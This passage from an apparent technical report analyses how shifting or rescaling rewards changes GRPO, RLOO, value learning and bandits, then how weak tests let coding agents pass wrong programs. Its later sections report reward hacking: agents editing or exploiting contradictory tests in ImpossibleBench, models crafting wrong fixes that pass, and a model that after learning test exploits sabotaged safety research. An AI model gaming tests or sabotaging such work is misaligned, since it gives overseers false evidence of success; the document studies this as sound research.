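Here ε is a small number, often 0.0001, that prevents division by zero. With b − aC in place of r, the constant b appears both in the program's own reward and in the mean, so the subtraction removes it. The advantages become

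GRPO: −(Cᵢ − mean cost)/(standard deviation of the costs + ε/a)

RLOO: −a(Cᵢ − mean cost of the others)

GRPO also cancels a, except in the term ε/a, which matters only if the rewards are tiny. Suppose one of four programs is accepted, so the standard deviation of the acceptance costs is 0.5. At a = 1, ε/a is 0.0001 and has almost no effect. At a = 0.001, ε/a is 0.1 and every advantage shrinks by a sixth.

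In RLOO, the factor a acts as a step size. The version in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) multiplies the advantage-weighted gradient by a step size η, so doubling a has the same effect as doubling η. This effect largely disappears with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the mean of the whole group gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, so the two ways of subtracting a mean differ only by a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation is therefore the only step in GRPO's advantage that changes what the model is trained to maximise.

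### A tiny difference can produce a full-size update

Suppose the model writes two groups of four programs for a problem with a hundred tests. In one group, the first program passes every test and the other three pass none. In the other group, the first program passes 51 tests and the other three pass 50 each.

| Pass rates | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.50, then −0.50 three times | 1, then −0.33 three times |
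| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.47, then −0.49 three times | 0.01, then −0.003 three times |

In the second group the mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing a lead of 0.0075 over the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.5. GRPO therefore pushes the model almost as hard towards a program that passed one extra test as towards the only program that works, while RLOO pushes a hundred times less hard towards the first than towards the second.

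Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, where they trained models to recommend films and books. Their reward for a title could be the share of people who had suggested it. If 40 people answered a request, a title that one of them named could receive the same advantage as a title that all 40 named, a fortyfold amplification. Rewards of 0 or 1 avoid the problem. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, their standard deviation is always between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it has nearly the same effect in every group. One run with the averaged reward diverged, but a run on another model, with added control over the length of the lists, did about as well as with a 0/1 reward. They therefore describe the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

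The division does more harm when small differences in reward are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise. When the rewards in a group are close together, the division magnifies the noise along with any real difference in quality. Removing the division improved results with a noisy reward learned from human preferences, and made little difference with sparse, exact rewards. Test verdicts are usually exact, but running times are noisy. If four correct programs differ only in timing noise, GRPO still ranks one of them far above the rest.

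The same thing happens with minor terms in a reward. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group is wrong, a small bonus for brevity determines all the advantages, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Under RLOO, the bonus would stay small.

The division also changes how much each problem counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that GRPO gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves, because their rewards vary little. The paper proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, without the division. Bay and Yearick give a formula for the effect when the reward is binary and groups are large. If p is the chance of solving a problem, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.09 then counts about twice as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, although the second change solves more problems. If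 a model can improve on some problems only by getting worse at others, GRPO and RLOO may favour different compromises. Switching between the binary reward and the negative of the acceptance cost still makes no difference to either algorithm.

### Why a constant can slow down value learning

Many older algorithms learn values, which are estimates of the return that will follow from a state or an action. Q-learning, for example, estimates a Q-value for each action in each state and prefers the action with the highest one. Adding a constant b to every reward in an endless task raises every value by b/(1 − γ), which can make the numbers the algorithm has to learn much larger.

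*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three states in a loop. One step earns 3 and the others earn nothing, so the average reward is 1. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences between these values matter for choosing actions, and the largest is about 2. The algorithm has to learn the common offset of 100 separately for each state, so small relative errors in the offset can hide the differences. Adding 9 to every reward would raise the offset to 1,000 and leave the differences unchanged.

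Reward centring removes most of this offset by subtracting the estimated average reward. Naik and colleagues tested it on a queueing task, where an agent with a limited number of free servers accepts or rejects jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8. They created five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Standard Q-learning performed very differently across the five versions, while Q-learning with centring performed about the same on all of them. With unshifted rewards and γ = 0.999, standard Q-learning learned values of around 1,434, compared with 0.51 with centring.

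A simple running average measures the average reward of the policy that collects the data, which may differ from the policy the agent is learning about. Naik and colleagues therefore also developed a version that corrects its estimate using the errors in the learned values. In a small test where one policy collected the data and another was evaluated, this version estimated the average much more accurately.

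Wan and colleagues later repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with four algorithms and 15 simulated-robot tasks. Adding 100 to every reward lowered the final performance in 59 of the 60 combinations. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the algorithm PPO lost 70% of its lead over a random policy and TD3 lost 96%. Centring the rewards removed the harm. The replication isn't fully independent, because Yi Wan worked on both papers. The shift was also extreme, since the unshifted policies on HalfCheetah earned only about 4 to 13 per step.

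*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) tests smaller shifts and identifies a different cause. Its agents defend a simulated network of ten computers, with a reward of 1 when no computer is compromised and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtracted a constant c between −0.5 and 1.5 from both rewards. At c = 1, the rewards become 0 and −1, which is the negative of a cost. The agents were trained with PPO, which learns values alongside a policy. At first, c had a large effect because the software limited the combined size of the value and policy updates. When errors in the values were large, the value updates took up most of this limit and the policy updates became very small.

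After the researchers separated the two limits and tuned the settings further, the constant mostly stopped mattering. With the simpler set of actions and a fixed order of moves, 249 of 250 runs found the best policy. Differences remained in the hardest setting, where the largest shift scored 4.98 and the others scored between 2.0 and 2.7 (lower is better). An earlier test in the same paper had found no harm from c = 1, so the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the software.

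Coding agents should suffer less from this problem. With a budget of T attempts, a constant b can add at most bT to a value when γ = 1, and a developer who trains with GRPO or RLOO doesn't need learned values at all. (Centring in runs that end needs the correction described in the previous section.)

### A shift changes what the learner expects from untried actions

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains another way a constant affects learning. Suppose one Q-learner receives potential-based shaping rewards, and a second receives none but starts with each Q-value higher than the first's by the state's potential Φ. Given the same experience, both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts.

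The proof compares the errors that drive the updates. Before any learning, the first learner's error is

r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) + γ × (best next Q-value) − (current Q-value)

The second learner has no shaping terms, but its best next Q-value is higher by Φ(next state) and its current one is higher by Φ(state), so its error is the same. Both learners therefore change their Q-values by the same amount. The values still differ by Φ(state), so the same argument applies to the next update. The two learners also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state, as in most common methods.

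Adding a constant b to every reward in an endless task is equivalent to using a potential of −b/(1 − γ), so adding 1 at γ = 0.9 has the same effect as starting all the Q-values 10 lower. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to neural networks. A positive shift makes untried actions look bad, so the agent sticks to what it knows, while a negative shift encourages it to explore by making those actions look good. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, a negative shift made Q-learning find the goal faster than a standard method that rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar places.

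In such tasks, the initial values can greatly affect how long an agent takes to first reach a goal. Wiewiora cites earlier results that this time may grow exponentially with the size of the task if the initial values are low, but grows only polynomially if they are high and the environment has no randomness.

Many learners start their estimates at zero, which is the worst possible result under the binary reward but the best possible under the negative of the acceptance cost. Switching from the first reward to the second therefore also changes these learners' initial values from pessimistic to optimistic.

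### LinUCB with shifted and rescaled rewards

LinUCB, the algorithm in PYTHALAB-MERA's controller, also starts its estimates at zero. If all situations look the same to it, and λ = 1, an option that it has tried n times receives the score

(sum of rewards)/(1 + n) + α/√(1 + n)

where α sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. Let α be 0.5, and suppose one option has led to an accepted program in four of eight attempts while another is untried.

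| Reward if accepted / rejected | Score of the tried option | Score of the untried option | LinUCB's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.44 + 0.17 = 0.61 | 0.50 | Tried |
| 0 / −1 | −0.44 + 0.17 = −0.28 | 0.50 | Untried |
| 0.1 / 0 | 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21 | 0.50 | Untried |
| 10 / 0 | 4.44 + 0.17 = 4.61 | 0.50 | Tried |

The reward in the second row is the reward in the first row minus 1. Under this reward, no option's estimate can exceed zero, and the bonus shrinks with each attempt, so LinUCB tries every option once before it repeats any. Under the reward in the first row, if an option succeeds on the first attempt, LinUCB repeats it.

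The last two rows rescale the reward without changing α. Multiplying rewards by 10 makes the bonus smaller relative to them, and multiplying them by 0.1 makes it larger. A developer can undo either change by multiplying α by the same number. To undo a shift, the developer needs a different starting estimate, for example one equal to the shift.

If PYTHALAB-MERA gave LinUCB the rescaled reward (r + 1)/2, a program with a syntax error on the first attempt would earn 0.5 instead of 0 (with the illustrative coefficients used earlier). After one such failure, the option's score would be 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, above the 0.50 of an untried option, so the controller would repeat the choice that had just failed. This effect shrinks with enough data, but PYTHALAB-MERA's main experiment provided very little.

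*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) tested such a shift on 530 datasets. Its algorithms choose an action in each situation, observe the cost and try to keep the total cost low. In one coding, a correct choice costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, like the acceptance cost. The other coding subtracts 1 from both, giving −1 and 0, which is the negative of the binary reward.

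| Algorithm | Datasets where −1/0 was significantly better | Datasets where 0/1 was significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with no deliberate exploration | 136 | 42 |
| ε-greedy, with occasional random choices | 99 | 27 |
| RegCB, a generalisation of LinUCB | 60 | 47 |

The −1/0 coding, which matches the binary reward, did better overall, even though it makes untried actions look bad. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is because learners are often wrong at first, and a wrong choice costs 0 under this coding, which makes the estimates less noisy. But among the 64 datasets with more than 10,000 examples, RegCB did better with the 0/1 coding, winning significantly on 18 and losing on 10. They also found that pessimistic initial estimates could hurt exploration on some problems, and that a baseline shared by all the actions could help by letting the learner adjust the estimates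 of untried actions along with the rest.

### When the scale of the reward changes the optimum

So far the best policy has stayed the same and only the learning has differed. Multiplying the reward can change the best policy itself if the objective also contains a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty, an earlier section gave the optimal probability of a program as proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/τ). With r = b − aC, this factor is

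exp(b/τ) × exp(−aC/τ)

The first part is the same for every program, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The constant a remains, and doubling it has the same effect as halving τ. Suppose the starting model writes an accepted program 20% of the time and τ = 1. The optimal policy writes one 40% of the time if a = 1 and 97% of the time if a = 5. Without the penalty, always writing an accepted program would be optimal in both cases.

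An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, has the same effect. In the formula that Sun, Han and colleagues use, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. Multiplying all the rewards by a number greater than 1 therefore makes the policy less random if α stays the same.

Where the developer puts the penalty also matters. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), RLOO subtracts the penalty from the reward before it computes the advantages, so increasing a weakens the penalty relative to the reward. GRPO usually keeps the penalty as a separate term. Its advantages don't depend on a (apart from ε), so multiplying the reward doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty. The spread of rewards in each group does affect that balance, and a group with tiny differences in reward can outweigh the penalty as easily as one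 with large differences.

This problem doesn't arise if there is no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many developers turn the penalty off when they train models with automatic checkers. The penalty was partly meant to keep a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based checker doesn't have this limitation.

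### Percentages do not survive a change of sign

Some algorithms are guaranteed to get within a certain percentage of the best possible result. Such guarantees do not carry over from rewards to costs. Success rates of 0.99 and 0.98 differ by about 1%, while the corresponding failure rates, 0.01 and 0.02, differ by a factor of two.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If the best rate is 99%, the algorithm may succeed only 89.1% of the time and fail 10.9% of the time, almost eleven times the lowest possible failure rate. A guarantee of at most twice the lowest failure rate would be much stronger here, since it would limit failures to 2%. On hard tasks, the guarantee based on success rate is stronger. If the best policy fails 60% of the time, a guarantee of at most twice that failure rate allows the algorithm to fail every time, while a guarantee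 of 90% of the best success rate still requires it to succeed at least 36% of the time.

Guarantees about differences in expected cost carry over to expected reward. If a policy's expected cost is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its expected reward is within 0.01a of the highest, provided the constant b adds the same amount for every policy.

This distinction matters for theories of how fast an algorithm learns. A learner's regret is its total cost minus that of the best policy in some set. A standard bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of tasks, n. A small-loss bound, also called a first-order bound, replaces n with the best policy's total cost. If each failure costs 1 and the best policy fails on 100 of 10,000 tasks, then, ignoring the other factors in the bounds, regret is at most about 100 under the standard bound and 10 under the small-loss bound. The learner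 would therefore fail on at most about 200 tasks under the first and 110 under the second.

A bound based on the total reward of the best policy would give no such benefit, because that total is 9,900 and its square root is still about 99. The regret is the same whether the developer counts failures or successes, but only the count of failures is small when the best policy is good. Bietti and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the known methods with small-loss bounds for this kind of problem were not computationally efficient.

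### The worst runs are in opposite tails

A developer may care more about the worst runs than about the average. A common measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. These runs have the lowest returns but the highest total costs, so a developer who replaces a reward with a cost also has to average the upper tail instead of the lower one.

Suppose policy P always fails exactly once before it passes. Policy Q passes on the first attempt in 90% of runs and fails all three attempts in the other 10%. The results below use γ = 1.

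| | Average total cost | Highest 10% of costs | Lowest 10% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |

A cautious developer who minimises the average of the highest costs selects P. If the software was written for rewards and still averages the lowest 10% of the numbers, it averages the costs of the agent's best runs, and minimising that average selects Q. The setting meant to make the agent cautious then makes it ignore its failures.

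The cyber-defence study measures its agents with a score that, unlike a reward, is better when lower, so the bad results are in the upper tail. In one comparison, agents trained with the simple 1/0 reward had a better average score than agents trained with a detailed set of penalties (1.48 against 1.57), but a worse upper-tail measure (2.97 against 2.32).

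## What if passing the tests is not the same as solving the task?

Tests only approximate what the user wanted, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Earlier sections covered two other gaps. A reward can select different behaviour from a cost built from the same tests, for example when runs stop early. A shaped reward can select different behaviour from the unshaped one, for example when an agent collects partial credit repeatedly. A developer can close those two gaps with the right constants and potentials. But affine transforms and potential-based shaping preserve the best policy of the original objective, so they don't correct faulty tests.

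### Acceptance cost 0, true cost 1

Suppose all ten tests for the median function use lists that are already sorted. A program that takes the middle of the list without sorting it passes every test, but for the list 3, 1, 2 it returns 1 instead of 2. Its acceptance cost is 0, but its true cost is 1, where the true cost is 0 for a program that does what the user asked and 1 for one that doesn't.

Policy X always submits this program. Policy Y sorts the list first, but 10% of the time it makes a mistake that the tests catch. Each has one attempt. The shaped reward below is the binary reward plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0.5 for the request.

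| | Acceptance cost C | Reward 10 − 13C | Shaped reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Maximising either reward selects X, as does minimising the acceptance cost, but minimising the true cost selects Y. No other function of the acceptance cost would help, because that cost is 0 for both X's program and a correct program.

In general, for a single attempt,

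expected true cost = expected acceptance cost + probability of accepted but wrong − probability of rejected but right

If the last two terms add the same amount for every policy, they don't affect the ranking, just as the constant b doesn't in runs of fixed length. Faulty tests change the ranking when some policies benefit from them more than others.

### How often are accepted programs wrong?

Many measurements use SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the fix that the project's developers wrote (the reference fix) and the tests they added with it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers checked by hand.

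*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests and ran them on both the reference fix and the agents' fixes. The researchers reviewed any differences in the results themselves and corrected the software that reads the test logs. Across SWE-bench Verified and another subset of SWE-bench, they found 345 wrong fixes that the benchmark had counted as passing.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated tests for code that the original tests never ran, then created plausible but wrong fixes and wrote tests to reject those too. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted fixes by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, while the tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same fixes. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected fixes by hand and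 found mostly ordinary mistakes, with wrong logic in 47 and an incomplete fix in 35.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited each accepted program. One model looked for requirements the program might violate and wrote tests for them. A test counted against the program only if the reference solution passed it, the program failed it, and a second model agreed that the task required the behaviour it checked. The audit rejected 34.4% of 4,487 accepted programs on five benchmarks. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tests written to avoid such weaknesses.

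The figure for DeepSWE is disputed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 1,344 accepted programs by five leading models on version 1.1 of the benchmark and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits used different models and runs, and Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. But 542 of the 1,344 programs (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task, so much of the disagreement seems to be about which differences count as errors.

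### What training on weak tests does

Rajan also checked data used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned from 5,016 runs selected because the final program passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these programs and compared them with the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the issue. No person labelled these cases, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless. With a second reviewer, the estimate was 6.4% if both had to call a fix wrong and 10.5% if only one did.

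How many tasks accept a wrong program also depends on how hard a model searches for one. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for wrong fixes that would pass, it succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, or 32.0% when it could not see part of the reference fix. These figures count any fix that behaves differently from the reference as wrong, so they may include some valid alternatives. A test suite that is adequate for one model may therefore be too weak for a newer one.

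A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out over training as random noise would. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured this effect in an experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Zhang used GRPO to train two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred generated tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, then scored both versions on new tasks with the larger kind of test suite.

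The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stronger tests, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not rise during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. GRPO helps explain this because it gives a right program and a wrong one the same advantage when both pass in the same group, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. However, in about 12% of the groups with a passing program, all the passing programs failed the stronger tests. Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or training beyond the few hundred updates tested, which are the cases that matter most for current agents.

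Training conditions can make the damage much worse. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters was trained on a binary reward with the tests visible in its prompt. It learned to exploit the tests and reached a pass rate of 92.0%, but scored only 1.8% on the paper's stricter measure.

The effects may also extend beyond code. Zhang cites a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave a model information about ways to exploit tests and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to exploit the tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. For example, it sabotaged safety research in 12% of the trials that tested for this.

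### When every pass breaks the specification

Honest mistakes are often hard to tell from exploits. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the task description. They either altered one expected answer or added a second test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description, so any program that passed had a true cost of 1.

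The agents could read and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the shorter, single-file problems with one altered answer. It passed 92% of the single-file problems with conflicting tests under a loose prompt, and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

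Allowing several submissions instead of one made exploitation more common. The average pass rate across all models rose from 33% to 38% on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. It also rose from 80% to 83% on the original tasks, so removing the extra attempts loses some real solutions.

An agent trained on acceptance might behave this way because exploiting the tests lowers its total cost. With ten attempts and γ = 1, following the description throughout gives a total cost of 10, while exploiting the tests immediately gives 0. An earlier section recommended penalising an agent that gives up as if all its unused attempts had failed. That rule would also give a total cost of 10 to an agent that immediately reports the contradiction, although the user needs that report. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate of exploiting the tests on the conflicting SWE-bench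 tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A developer who trains with this option has to give an honest report a lower total cost than ten failures, without encouraging agents to use it to avoid hard tasks.

These are 2025 models, and the experiment measured how they behaved after training, not which rewards had caused the behaviour.

### Partial credit can help or hurt

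Suppose one of ten tests contradicts the task description. An honest program passes the other nine, while an attempt to exploit the tests passes all ten with probability 0.8 and otherwise passes none. The binary reward is 0 for the honest program and averages 0.8 for the exploit. The pass rate is 0.9 for the honest program and averages 0.8 for the exploit, so maximising it favours the honest program. If the exploit always worked, maximising either reward would favour it, but its lead would be 0.1 under the pass rate and 1 under the binary reward.

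Partial credit can also reward programs for the wrong reasons, as it did with the brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests. In the *Agnostics* experiment with credit for wrong answers, the reward from partial credit rose faster during training than the reward for full passes.

The risk is greater when the agent itself can produce the evidence of progress. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit for progress messages that a program prints, such as a message that the data has loaded. A separate copy of the model adds the print statements to the code, because the agent in training could otherwise learn to print the messages without doing the work.

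There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the binary reward solved nearly the same training problems as models trained on the pass rate. But they counted a problem as solved if a program passed its unit tests, so this comparison can't show which reward produced more wrong programs that passed. Zhang scored the models with stronger tests, but compared two binary rewards. Using stronger tests to compare models trained on the binary reward with models trained on the pass rate would answer the question more directly.

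### Stricter tests also reject correct programs

Developers can hide the tests, add more of them, or let a second judge reject programs that pass. All three change the acceptance cost, but it still has only two values, so maximising the binary reward is still the same as minimising that cost. All three can also reject correct programs.

Hiding the tests reduced exploitation to nearly zero in *ImpossibleBench*, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance but still allowed some exploits. Hidden tests can also be weak. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, and the wrong fixes that *SWE-ABS* found had all passed them.

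A hidden test may also require something the agent could not have known. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function by a name that the description didn't give, so most correct fixes would fail. These problems were unusually hard, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because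 their tests check too little.

Extra tests can be wrong too. On 53 of 500 tasks, the tests generated for *SWE-ABS* required incidental details of the reference fix, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong fixes, 65 of 105 failed on the reference fix. Running each new test on the reference fix catches that error, but it doesn't catch tests that reject a different correct solution. In Zhang's experiment, only about half of the rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests were actually wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

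Agents that write their own tests make both kinds of error. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), checks that four coding agents wrote from task descriptions missed a violation on 18% to 35% of 291 tasks and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to software in stages. The hidden tests passed in 50.4% of all stages and in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, so passing its own tests was almost no evidence that the agent had succeeded.

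A judge that can only reject programs, like the optional one in PYTHALAB-MERA, can't let through a program that failed the tests, even if the program is correct. Suppose the tests accept 100 programs, 20 of them wrong, and the judge rejects 60% of the wrong programs and 10% of the right ones. It removes 12 wrong programs and 8 right ones, which reduces the share of wrong programs from 20% to 10%. If only 2 of the 100 were wrong, the same judge would remove about 1 wrong program and 10 right ones.

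The 60% in this example is realistic for complex tasks. The model-based judges that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of exploits on single-file problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Whether such a judge is worth using depends on what share of accepted programs are wrong to begin with. For DeepSWE, that share was 0.9% in one audit and 43.5% in the other.
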